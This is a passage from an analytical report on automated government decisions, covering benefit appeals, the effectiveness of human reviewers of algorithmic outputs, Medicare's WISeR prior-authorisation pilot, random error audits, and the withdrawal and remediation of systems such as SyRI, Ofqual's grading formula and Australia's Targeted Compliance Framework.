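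Suppose 1,000 people in Britain appeal against the loss of £100 a week, wait 35 weeks and win in 60 per cent of cases. If the agency stops their payments during the wait, it withholds £2.1 million from the 600 who eventually win. If it continues them, it pays £1.4 million to the 400 who lose, some of which it may never get back. But continued payment would attract weaker appeals. If the number of appellants doubled and the success rate fell to 40 per cent, the agency would pay £4.2 million to those who lost. Faster hearings would reduce the cost under either policy.

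This protection doesn't help new applicants such as Thandi, who have no existing payment to continue. An agency could offer them a provisional payment when they point to a plausible mistake in their appeal, but someone would have to read the appeal soon after it arrived.

The burden of proof matters most when neither side has complete evidence. If nobody can find an old payslip, that counts against the agency when it has to prove the debt, but a claimant who has to disprove the debt loses her case. Robodebt shifted the burden to claimants, which Carney counts among the reasons it was unlawful.

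For some facts, the agency can't reasonably carry the whole burden of proof. SASSA can prove that R700 entered Thandi's account, but only she and her brother know what it was for. It would be fairer to ask her for an explanation and require the agency to produce evidence if it rejects a believable one. The form of the hearing can also affect whether people get to explain themselves. In Northern Ireland, 58.2 per cent of benefit appeals with an oral hearing succeeded in the year to March 2026, a higher rate than for those without one (Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* (2026)). People with stronger cases may be more likely to choose an oral hearing, which could explain some of the difference.

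Publishing tribunal decisions costs little and would have helped the later Robodebt appellants. But it helps only when a tribunal decides the case. When the DWP changes a PIP award before the hearing, the claimant gets her money months earlier, but there is no ruling for others to use. Agencies could therefore also publish anonymised reasons for those changes. South Africa, with a million appeals a month, would learn more from a monthly count by reason for refusal. A sudden rise in disputes about one database would suggest that its records were out of date.

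A group claim can help people who never understood their notice, because a few claimants can win a ruling for thousands. The Tennessee plaintiffs did this through a class action, and the South African organisations by suing in the public interest. A court can also examine the rule behind all the decisions, while an official reviewing one file may have no power to change that rule.

The main drawback is delay. The Tennessee case took more than four years to reach its 2024 ruling. By November 2026, the South African case had lasted over three years. Someone the agency wrongly refused every month during that time would have missed about R15,000 in grants.

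## Does a human reviewer catch the system's errors?

Few wrong decisions reach an appeal, so many laws also require a person to check what the software produces. The official who looked at Elena's score for two minutes and the one who approved Dana's payment without suspecting a problem with the threshold were both such reviewers. Whether a reviewer helps depends on her task, the evidence she can see and what happens to her if she disagrees with the software.

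### Approving, sampling and overriding

Agencies use human reviewers in three ways.

| Role | What the reviewer does | What she needs most | Errors she tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Confirms or changes every result before it takes effect | Time, and the evidence behind the result | A wrong rule that makes every case look normal |
| Reviewing a sample | Decides randomly chosen cases again | Power to get the whole system corrected | Rare errors |
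| Overriding on request | Looks again when someone objects | Legal power to replace the result | Errors nobody complains about |

Checking every output properly before approving it takes a lot of staff. If software produces 5,000 results a week and each takes ten minutes to check, the agency needs about 22 full-time reviewers. At one minute each, it needs two or three, but they have time to do little more than read the screen. An agency that bought the software to save money will be tempted to choose the one-minute check.

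Sampling is cheaper and better for finding patterns, provided the sample is large enough. A fault that affects one decision in 200 has a 39 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 100, but a 95 per cent chance in a sample of 600. The sample should include cases the software approved or did not flag, because those can be wrong too.

A reviewer in any role needs information that doesn't come from the software. If she sees only a score of 75, she can only agree with it or guess. She also needs the authority to change the result. Australia's aged care assessors lost that authority.

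Finally, the reviewer must not risk more by disagreeing with the system than by agreeing with it. An official who clears a flagged claim that later proves fraudulent has made a mistake that is clearly her own, while one who wrongly confirms the flag can blame the software. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations that use such tools, people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly. This accountability helps claimants only if officials have to answer for wrongly confirming a flag as well as for wrongly clearing one.

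### How a reviewer can add errors

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong result or by rejecting a right one. Psychologists use "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a machine and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject its advice even when it is good.

Suppose software gets a share e of its results wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong results and spoils a share d of the right ones. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

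e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the software's wrong results but wrongly changes 4 per cent of the right ones. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, she leaves 40 of them and adds 36, so the total falls to 76. If an update reduces the software's errors to 50, the same reviewer leaves 20 and adds 38. The total then rises from 50 to 58, so the agency would make fewer errors without her review.

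Accurate software may still need a reviewer, because the errors she corrects may do more harm than the ones she introduces. A reviewer who introduces 38 small overpayments but corrects 30 errors that would have taken away families' income is still worth having. But an agency can't tell whether its reviewers help unless it knows how often they correct the system's errors and how often they change correct decisions to wrong ones. It could estimate both rates by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work.

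### What experiments have found

In 2022, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the best-known experiments on public decisions, conducted in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction and other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert.

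In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

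Summaries often mention only the second result. It is a reason to watch for selective use of advice, but the experiment with actual officials does not confirm that they use advice selectively. Those officials had just lived through a national scandal, and others might behave differently. The experiment does not appear to have been repeated in 2025 or 2026.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience may explain why they followed incorrect advice less often, but did not make them noticeably more willing to accept correct advice.

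The European Commission's research centre ran a larger test of whether people correct discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

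The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 worked alone. The second got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third got recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, because the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who worked without a model tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model showed no gender preference, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

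But the professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following the model every time. They were therefore reluctant to take a model's advice but still absorbed some of its bias, a combination that neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes on its own.

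The experiment is limited as evidence about government because the participants were not officials, the stakes were a few euros, and the pay rewarded picking a good performer rather than correcting unfairness. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they put their company's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. They also complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. Benefits officials have the same problem, since they seldom hear what happened to the people they refused.

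The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for the result. It adds that a user's first experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour. An official who sees only correct results in the first month may therefore be poorly prepared to catch an error later.

### The call screeners of Allegheny County

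Some of the best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls from people who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected, and decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, software has given the staff a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family.

For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) recalculates the correct scores and compares them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

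The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. If a caller described a serious injury and the score was 3, the screener had reason to doubt the score. The British staff who suspended child benefit based on a flight record had much less to compare it with.

In a 2022 study of the same hotline, Cheng and colleagues compared four years of screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The screeners reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation from 20 per cent to 9 per cent. This shows that they did more than approve scores, though their decisions were not necessarily better, since they might have missed some children in danger.

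Neither study shows that screeners caught every wrong score. Both are several years old and concern one county, where experienced staff used a tool that covers one question. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on software, so the same staff might do worse with a longer queue of calls.

### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

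Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green first argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. They defer to wrong advice, and when they override advice, they typically do so in the wrong cases. He cites studies in which people's use of algorithmic advice showed racial bias, and evidence that American judges often depart from risk scores in ways that make outcomes worse.

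If a policy assumes that reviewers will catch errors, an agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have to reject as too unreliable. Suppose a fraud model is wrong about half the people it flags. The agency requires an official to confirm each flag, gives her 200 flags a day to review, and tells the public that a human makes every decision. When a family loses its benefit by mistake, the agency and the company that sold the model can both blame the official, who had no say in choosing the model or setting her workload.

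HMRC claimed that its child benefit suspensions were not automated, because staff carried them out. This similarly drew attention away from the flight data and the decision to suspend payments before investigating.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

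The first step of his argument is the weaker one. Much of the evidence he relies on comes from experiments with members of the public, who know less about the cases than officials do, and the Allegheny screeners did depart from the software more often when it was wrong. These objections don't undermine the second step, because an agency can still give its reviewers too little time or information and describe them as a safeguard.

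### The reply: design the job properly

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) is a report on American public benefits by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. It accepts most of the evidence that reviewers struggle, and concludes that agencies should improve the reviewers' job. It also cites Green's paper for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, although Green argues nearly the opposite.

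The report proposes that reviewers see what the claimant wrote, the software's reading of it, the factors behind the result and the system's known faults. It also says agencies should add staff and review time as caseloads grow, and avoid targets that reward speed. It cites an experiment in which wrong advice swayed people less if they saw it only after reaching their own view. An agency could copy this by hiding the score until the official has recorded a provisional decision, though that takes longer.

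Other proposals concern the people above the reviewer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that if a formula regularly gives too little care to people with cerebral palsy, senior staff should correct the formula instead of expecting caseworkers to adjust every case. They also want managers to investigate any sudden drop in the rate of overrides, because the software may have improved or a new target may have made staff stop checking.

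The authors expect the cost of human oversight to reduce the savings that led the agency to automate. If an agency can't review cases in time, they suggest it consider deciding in the claimant's favour until it can. That would give managers a strong reason to hire enough reviewers, but the agency would lose money on invalid claims.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's reply explains persuasively what goes wrong, but much of it is untested. They acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which form of oversight works best in benefits, and that nobody yet knows what training reviewers need. Green would answer that an agency shouldn't use the tool until it has found out both. The two sides agree more than this suggests, since Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also say the most effective protection is not to use an algorithm where it doesn't fit.

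### WISeR: reviewers who work for a company paid to refuse

An American programme that began in January 2026 shows how much the reviewer's employer can matter. Traditional Medicare, unlike the private Medicare Advantage plans, had mostly paid for treatment without requiring approval first. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), six technology companies, each covering one state, now use AI to check requests for certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

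The government had reason to look at these treatments. Average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to a KFF analysis cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Doctors who are paid for each treatment also have an incentive to overtreat.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, describes the human reviewer's role in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). Before a company refuses a request, one of its clinicians must conduct a medical review and confirm that the treatment does not meet Medicare's rules. The guide requires no such confirmation for an approval. The company should answer within three days, or two in urgent cases, but the guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review.

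The clinicians work for companies that earn money from refusals. For each one that stands, CMS calculates

payment = average cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average cost is what Medicare usually spends on the treatment in that area. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare already refused in 2025 as medically unnecessary. The quality multiplier is 100 per cent for companies with good quality scores, 95 per cent for those with middling scores and 90 per cent for those with the worst.

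Suppose a treatment costs $2,000 on average and Medicare used to refuse 10 per cent of claims for it. A company with top scores gets 2,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $450 for refusing a claim, and a company with the worst scores gets $405. Neither gets anything for approving one. A company therefore loses $45 per refusal for having the worst scores rather than the best, but at least $405 for approving a claim instead of refusing it.

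CMS also limits this incentive by paying the company nothing if it approves the same request after the doctor resubmits it within 120 days, and by taking the money back if an appeal succeeds later. But the company still gains from wrong refusals that aren't reversed. If it wrongly refuses 100 requests for the $2,000 treatment and doctors get 70 of them reversed, it keeps $450 for each of the other 30, or $13,500.

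Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. But they can't formally appeal until they have provided the treatment, submitted a claim and had it refused. If a doctor won't take that financial risk, the patient has no refused claim to appeal.

Cohere Health, which covers Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Even then, the software determines which requests clinicians see, and clinicians may take the lack of an automatic approval as a sign that something is wrong.

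### What the WISeR figures show

EFF sued for records and obtained status reports from the programme's first three months. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in that time, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Texas officials estimated that 62 per cent of the state's requests were approved at the first attempt, according to a Washington Post investigation described in HEALTH CARE un-covered.

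These are refusal rates, not error rates. A company can refuse a request because of a technical mistake in the paperwork that the doctor may correct the next day. The rates also can't be compared between states. Innovaccer, which covers Ohio, told CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. A low refusal rate in Ohio during that period would not be evidence of how Innovaccer's clinicians review requests.

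The records suggest that reviewers worked under pressure. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that one request went unanswered for 83 days and that CMS asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct problems. Executives told KFF Health News that they were still adding features in the spring (CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). The head of the office that runs the programme said it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care".

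No official total of refusals and reversals for the whole programme appears to be public. In a June letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for the numbers approved, refused and dismissed in each state, and for the appeal rate. Those figures would help, but they would not show whether the clinicians catch the software's mistakes. To measure this, CMS would need to publish how often clinicians disagreed with the software, and have independent doctors decide a random sample of the same requests without seeing the software's or the clinicians' answers.

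HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared treatment in the six states with treatment in the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15 per cent and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent, relative to earlier levels. Part of the fall may come from cases no reviewer saw, because doctors stopped offering a treatment to avoid the paperwork. Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

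### Officials without software

Poor results from people working with software don't prove that they would do better alone. Officials also make mistakes without it, and they differ from one another, as the two assessors who visited Ruth did. Michigan's fraud software reportedly produced fewer false accusations when staff took part, but nobody measured what staff would have decided without it.

In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants without a model were also biased, favouring women and German applicants. They earned about as much as those who received a model's advice, so on average the advice did not improve people's choices.

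The closest evidence from a real public decision is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk score in some criminal cases and not in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. Each case was decided only once, with or without the score, so the trial compares similar groups of cases. The trial also covers only bail decisions, where the judge hears from both sides.

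No published study appears to have compared benefits officials' decisions on the same cases with and without a tool. An agency could run one with 300 closed files whose correct answers it has since established. One group of officials would decide the files from the evidence alone, another would also see the software's result, and the agency would compare the accuracy of both groups with that of the software. Having several officials decide each file would show how much their decisions differ. The agency should include enough files that the software got wrong, because if the software were right on every file, an official who accepted every result without reading the file would get a perfect score.

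## How are failing systems found, stopped and put right?

An agency can learn how often its system is wrong by having someone decide a random sample of past cases again, without waiting for appeals or relying on the official using it.

### Checking decisions at random

If a share p of decisions is wrong and the agency checks n of them, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 cases includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 cases, the true error rate is therefore probably below 1 per cent. But an error rate of 0.5 per cent, which means 5,000 wrong decisions in every million, would still produce a sample with no errors about one time in five.

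Measuring an error rate takes more cases than detecting a problem. At a 1 per cent error rate, a sample of 300 contains about three errors, but three errors are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. The table shows roughly how many cases an agency needs to be right 95 per cent of the time.

| Aim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one error when 1% of decisions are wrong | 300 |
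| See at least one error when 0.1% are wrong | 3,000 |
| Estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point | 1,500 |
| Estimate a rate of about 1% to within a quarter of a point | 6,100 |

Errors that affect only a small group are easy to miss. Suppose 2 per cent of claimants are foster carers, and a fault makes 10 per cent of the decisions about them wrong while everyone else's are right. The overall error rate is 0.2 per cent, so a random sample of 300 decisions has only a 45 per cent chance of including an error. The agency would need to sample about 1,500 decisions to raise that chance to 95 per cent. A sample of 30 decisions about foster carers would give about the same chance, but the agency would have to think of checking that group separately.

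Reviewers make mistakes too. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong and a reviewer also marks 1 per cent of the correct ones as wrong, she will report an error rate nearly double the true one. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported error.

Reviewers also have to compare automated decisions with the law. In Australia, 985 income support cancellations were unlawful for the same reason, that officials had not used their discretion. A reviewer who checked any one of them against the Act could have found the defect. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department's checks focused mainly on the content of officials' decisions. The Ombudsman also received no assurance that the department's software tests compared the system with the law.

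### Four withdrawals

Once someone has found a fault, somebody has to stop the system. Four European cases show how differently that can happen.

| System | How long it ran | Who forced the withdrawal | Evidence that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Dutch welfare fraud detection | About five years under its own legislation | A court, after campaigners sued | The government would not disclose the model |
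| Visa streaming, Britain | About five years | The Home Office, facing a lawsuit | Its use of nationality; no court ruled on it |
| Exam grades, England | Four days after the A-level results | Ministers and the exam regulator, after protests | The grades themselves |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | A pilot lasting months | The city | The pilot's results for different groups |

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch municipalities and national agencies combine records on the residents of a neighbourhood, including their taxes, benefits, housing and debts. A model then flagged people for fraud investigators. The authorities used SyRI in a handful of mostly poor neighbourhoods and did not tell residents individually that the model had scored them. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers took the government to court.

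On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the model and its risk indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and they found the safeguards too weak to justify using so much personal data. The government did not appeal. The court had no evidence of SyRI's error rate, so the ruling does not prove that the system accused the wrong people, although it is sometimes cited as proof of this.

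From 2015, Britain's Home Office used software to label visa applications green, amber or red. The software took account of a secret list of nationalities, and officers gave red applications more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology through the courts, argued that this was discriminatory and self-reinforcing, because refusing more people from one country made that country look riskier and led to more red labels for its citizens. In August 2020, before a hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. It did not accept the allegations, so the legal question remained open. Stopping the tool did not help people whom officers had already refused after a red rating.

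The English exam case moved much faster. The pandemic prevented pupils from sitting their exams in 2020, so teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the class. Ofqual, the exam regulator, fitted the ranking to the school's results from earlier years, adjusted for how well the 2020 pupils had done in previous exams. Suppose one pupil in a chemistry class of 25 had failed in each of the past three years. Unless the 2020 class had a stronger record, the formula would give a fail to the pupil ranked last, even if her teacher had predicted a C.

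The formula had less influence on small classes, because their past results were a poor guide. In the smallest classes, pupils got their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. This favoured private schools, where small classes are more common. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. After four days of protests, pupils got their teachers' grades unless the formula had given them a higher one.

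A lowered grade was not necessarily a mistake, since teachers tend to be optimistic. The share of A-level grades at A or A* was about 25 per cent the year before, about 28 per cent under the formula and about 38 per cent after the reversal. The formula was unfair to some individuals, but the method that replaced it was too generous on average.

Amsterdam built Smart Check to select welfare applications for further investigation. According to a 2025 account by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, the first version, trained on past investigations, wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reduced this bias by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also reportedly did no better than caseworkers,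 and the city abandoned it.

The pilot exposed a problem that tests on old files had missed, because a correction fitted to past applicants can fail with new ones. The city detected this only because it recorded applicants' sex and nationality and compared results between groups. But it then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose past decisions may have been the source of the first model's bias.

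How quickly each system ended depended largely on who could see its results. Every pupil received a grade on the same morning, and teachers could compare the grades with their own predictions. People scored by SyRI or the visa tool seldom knew about the score, so stopping those systems took years and legal action. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, according to the same account, and found out whether it worked before using it on everyone.

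### Why Australia took ten months to pause

Australia's employment department chose to pause parts of its system for penalising job seekers, repair them and restart them. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, contracted private companies set compulsory tasks for most job seekers, such as appointments and job applications, and record a demerit each time someone fails to do one without a valid reason. At five demerits, Services Australia checks whether the person can meet the requirements. If it decides they can, they lose one week's payment for the next failure and two weeks' for the second. The third cancels their payment, and they cannot get it again for four weeks.

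The software had contained faults since the framework started in July 2018. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, two of them kept 1,165 people at the penalty stage for too long. The repair caused another fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

Outside lawyers raised the possibility of unlawful cancellations in September 2023, while advising the department on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The 985 unlawful cancellations averaged about 36 a month, so about 350 of them probably happened during the ten months of delay.

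The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unclear whether the first warning justified a pause but was sure that the March draft did. The costs suggest that even the first warning was enough. Four weeks of the payment came to about A$1,400 to A$1,700 at 2025 rates, so keeping 36 people a month on it would have cost the government roughly A$50,000 to A$60,000 a month. The government would have lost only that money if the lawyers had been wrong. They were right, and people already living below the poverty line lost the payments.

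The pause also covered only one section of the Act. The software cancelled the payments of 45 more people under another section before the department paused those cancellations too, on 24 September 2024. This second section applies when the department has suspended a payment and the person doesn't get back in touch within four weeks. The software counted the four weeks from the notice that the person had failed a requirement, instead of the later notice saying what they had to do about it. If the notices went out on 1 and 3 March, the person had until 31 March, but the software would cancel the payment on 29 March.

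The department did not announce the July 2024 pause. It briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November and explained the problem to a Senate committee in February 2025, then paused more types of penalty in March and July 2025. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the department had unlawfully cancelled, but an average of 16 per cent of people using the service.

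Several reviews followed, including the one by Deloitte, which later refunded part of its fee. Deloitte could not vouch for the system's decisions. A separate legal review examined whether officials were applying the Act properly. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the government set aside A$44 million for repairs, compensation and, above all, more human decision-makers.

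### What restarted in October 2026

Simon Duggan, secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), promised to resume each paused power only when satisfied it would operate lawfully (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two of them. It can again cancel the payment of a suspended job seeker who doesn't reconnect within four weeks, and suspend the payment of a job seeker who refuses suitable work.

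Before the restart, DEWR erased everyone's recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions. A person who now misses a requirement has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage before suspension. DEWR says it has corrected the date calculation, made its notices clearer and set up a unit to monitor the system. Staff at the private companies must complete training before they can use the penalty functions. Before suspending a person's payment, they must also declare that they are satisfied the person refused work.

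Five welfare and legal organisations on the department's advisory group opposed the restart in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, published by The Antipoverty Centre (2026). They said the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making, and that callers to its helpline routinely waited more than three hours. They also pointed out that suspensions had continued throughout the supposed pause.

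The groups want the whole framework abolished, so no repair would satisfy them. But their complaint about the helpline is serious, because someone with five business days to save her payment may need to speak to a person. They are also right that a promised safeguard was missing. In 2022 Parliament required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, covering matters such as fairness, bias and privacy in automated employment services. The department consulted on a draft in September 2026 but had not adopted it when the cancellations resumed.

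The government and the Antipoverty Centre are partly talking about different powers when they discuss human oversight. The government has promised that officials will consider people's circumstances before the department reduces or cancels payments for persistent failures. The department has kept that power paused and expects to resume it in early 2027. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objects that the cancellations already under way do not require human oversight. DEWR's list of improvements includes no check by an official immediately before such a cancellation.

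These cancellations can also affect the most people. There were more than 80,000 in one year before the pause, according to the joint statement. If 1 per cent of that number were wrong, there would be 800 errors a year, almost as many as the unlawful cancellations that began the affair. Economic Justice Australia, one of the five organisations, estimates from its own analysis that the department has illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. This is not a finding by a court or the Ombudsman, who has noted concerns about this section but did not investigate it.

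DEWR erased earlier failures, so the first cancellations for not reconnecting could hardly come before the end of November 2026. The department could test its assurances by asking independent lawyers to decide a random sample of 1,500 of these cancellations again, and publishing the result.

### Six steps to put an error right

Once it has stopped a faulty system, an agency still has to:

1. freeze the recovery of any money it may have claimed wrongly;
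2. identify everyone affected, including people who never complained;
3. recompute each decision under the correct rule;
4. repay what each person should have received;
5. compensate people for further losses, such as an eviction;
6. publish what went wrong, how many people it affected and how many it has repaid.

Freezing deductions comes first because the agency has to pay back any more money it takes for false debts. An agency that keeps taking £20 a week from each of 10,000 people while it investigates adds £200,000 a week to its refund bill.

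An agency needs searchable records to identify the people affected by an error. In New Zealand, a new law required some beneficiaries to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. So many replied on paper that the Ministry of Social Development fell behind and wrongly suspended payments to some who had replied. The ministry repaid those affected but could not say how many there were or how long they had gone without money, because the information was in individual client files (Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*). Without a count, outsiders cannot confirm that the ministry found them all. A searchable field for the date each form arrived would have let it list every suspension that came after a reply.

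A decision is easy to recompute when the error is a wrong number, such as the outdated threshold in Dana's case, but it may be impossible to recompute when the error is that nobody exercised judgment. For the 985 Australian cancellations, DEWR had to work out whether an official in 2022 would have decided not to cancel in a particular person's case if they had known they could. The official never considered the question, so there is no record of their reasoning. The private companies' notes were little help. In Services Australia interviews that the Commonwealth Ombudsman observed, the background the companies had recorded about job seekers appeared minimal and generic.

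The department could have repaid everyone instead of examining each case. That would have cost roughly A$520,000 for the 360 people it had not repaid by December 2025, at an average of about A$1,445 each. Some of them would have lost the payment anyway, but examining each case also costs money, and the job seeker loses out if the department guesses wrong. The Robodebt refunds were simpler because they covered every debt based on averaging, whether or not the person had been overpaid.

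Repayment and compensation also cover different losses. The average repayment was close to four weeks of benefit, so little or none of it can have been for late fees, borrowing or distress. People had to apply separately to be compensated for those. The department recommended payment for 651 of the 964 people. Of the about 300 others, only 54 sent more information to support a second review.

Its letters made this harder. The first did not give the date of the cancellation, and someone who doesn't know which cancellation is in dispute will struggle to find the right bank statement. The last told people who had succeeded that they would be paid, but not how much.

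The department has changed its approach to the much larger group whose payments it may have wrongly cancelled for not reconnecting. Since October 2026 it has been searching its data and inviting people in batches to claim for financial and non-financial loss. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* acknowledges that the department was at fault and promises simple processes. The department will still consider whether the person had found a job, earned too much to qualify or was receiving another payment at the time (DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*). This is better than sending people to look for a form, but many may never answer. If half of those invited reply, the other half will go uncompensated, even though the department already knows their names and when it cancelled their payments. It could at least repay the missed benefit automatically and require a claim only for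 any further loss.

### The Dutch compensation operation

The Dutch government has had to put things right for tens of thousands of families who lost childcare benefit. Some lost it after a risk model selected them, and others through broader fraud investigations. In March 2020 the government set aside about €500 million for this, but later official estimates of the total cost were more than ten times as high.

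At first, officials assessed each family's case in detail, which meant reconstructing several years of childcare hours, invoices, payments and letters. This took so long that few parents got an answer. If a full review takes 80 hours and a caseworker works 1,500 hours a year, 60,000 reviews would take one caseworker 3,200 years.

In December 2020 the government therefore promised €30,000 to every parent who passed a quicker initial check. Those who had lost more would get a full assessment later. The government also paused debt collection and later cancelled or took over many debts, because creditors could otherwise have seized the money as soon as it arrived.

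A flat payment is fast but imprecise. Suppose three parents lost €4,000, €25,000 and €90,000, and each receives €30,000. The first two get more than they lost, while the third is still €60,000 short and has to join a slow queue for the rest. The families who suffered most, perhaps by losing a home or a business, therefore wait longest to be fully compensated.

The offer also drew far more people than the 26,000 parents in early official estimates. By 2025 about 69,000 had applied, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. An application did not prove harm, and the government had no reliable list of victims to check it against. The government later extended the scheme to the children of affected parents, paying them €2,000 to €10,000 depending on their age. In 2025, more than four years after the cabinet resigned over the affair, thousands of parents were still waiting for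 a decision on their full losses.

Missing records caused part of the delay. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that were largely blacked out. The tax authority had also reportedly destroyed thousands of old files on parents' objections. If a destroyed file held the only copy of an invoice a parent had sent in, nobody could work out what she should have received or whether the authority had been right to call her claim unproven.

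Officials could demand other proof, but that would repeat the original injustice, in which families lost everything over a missing receipt. Another route, developed with a foundation, starts from the parent's own account of what happened and applies standard amounts to different kinds of loss. This pays some people for losses they could not prove in court, which is reasonable because the state itself failed to keep the records. However, it also makes exaggerated accounts harder to tell from true ones.
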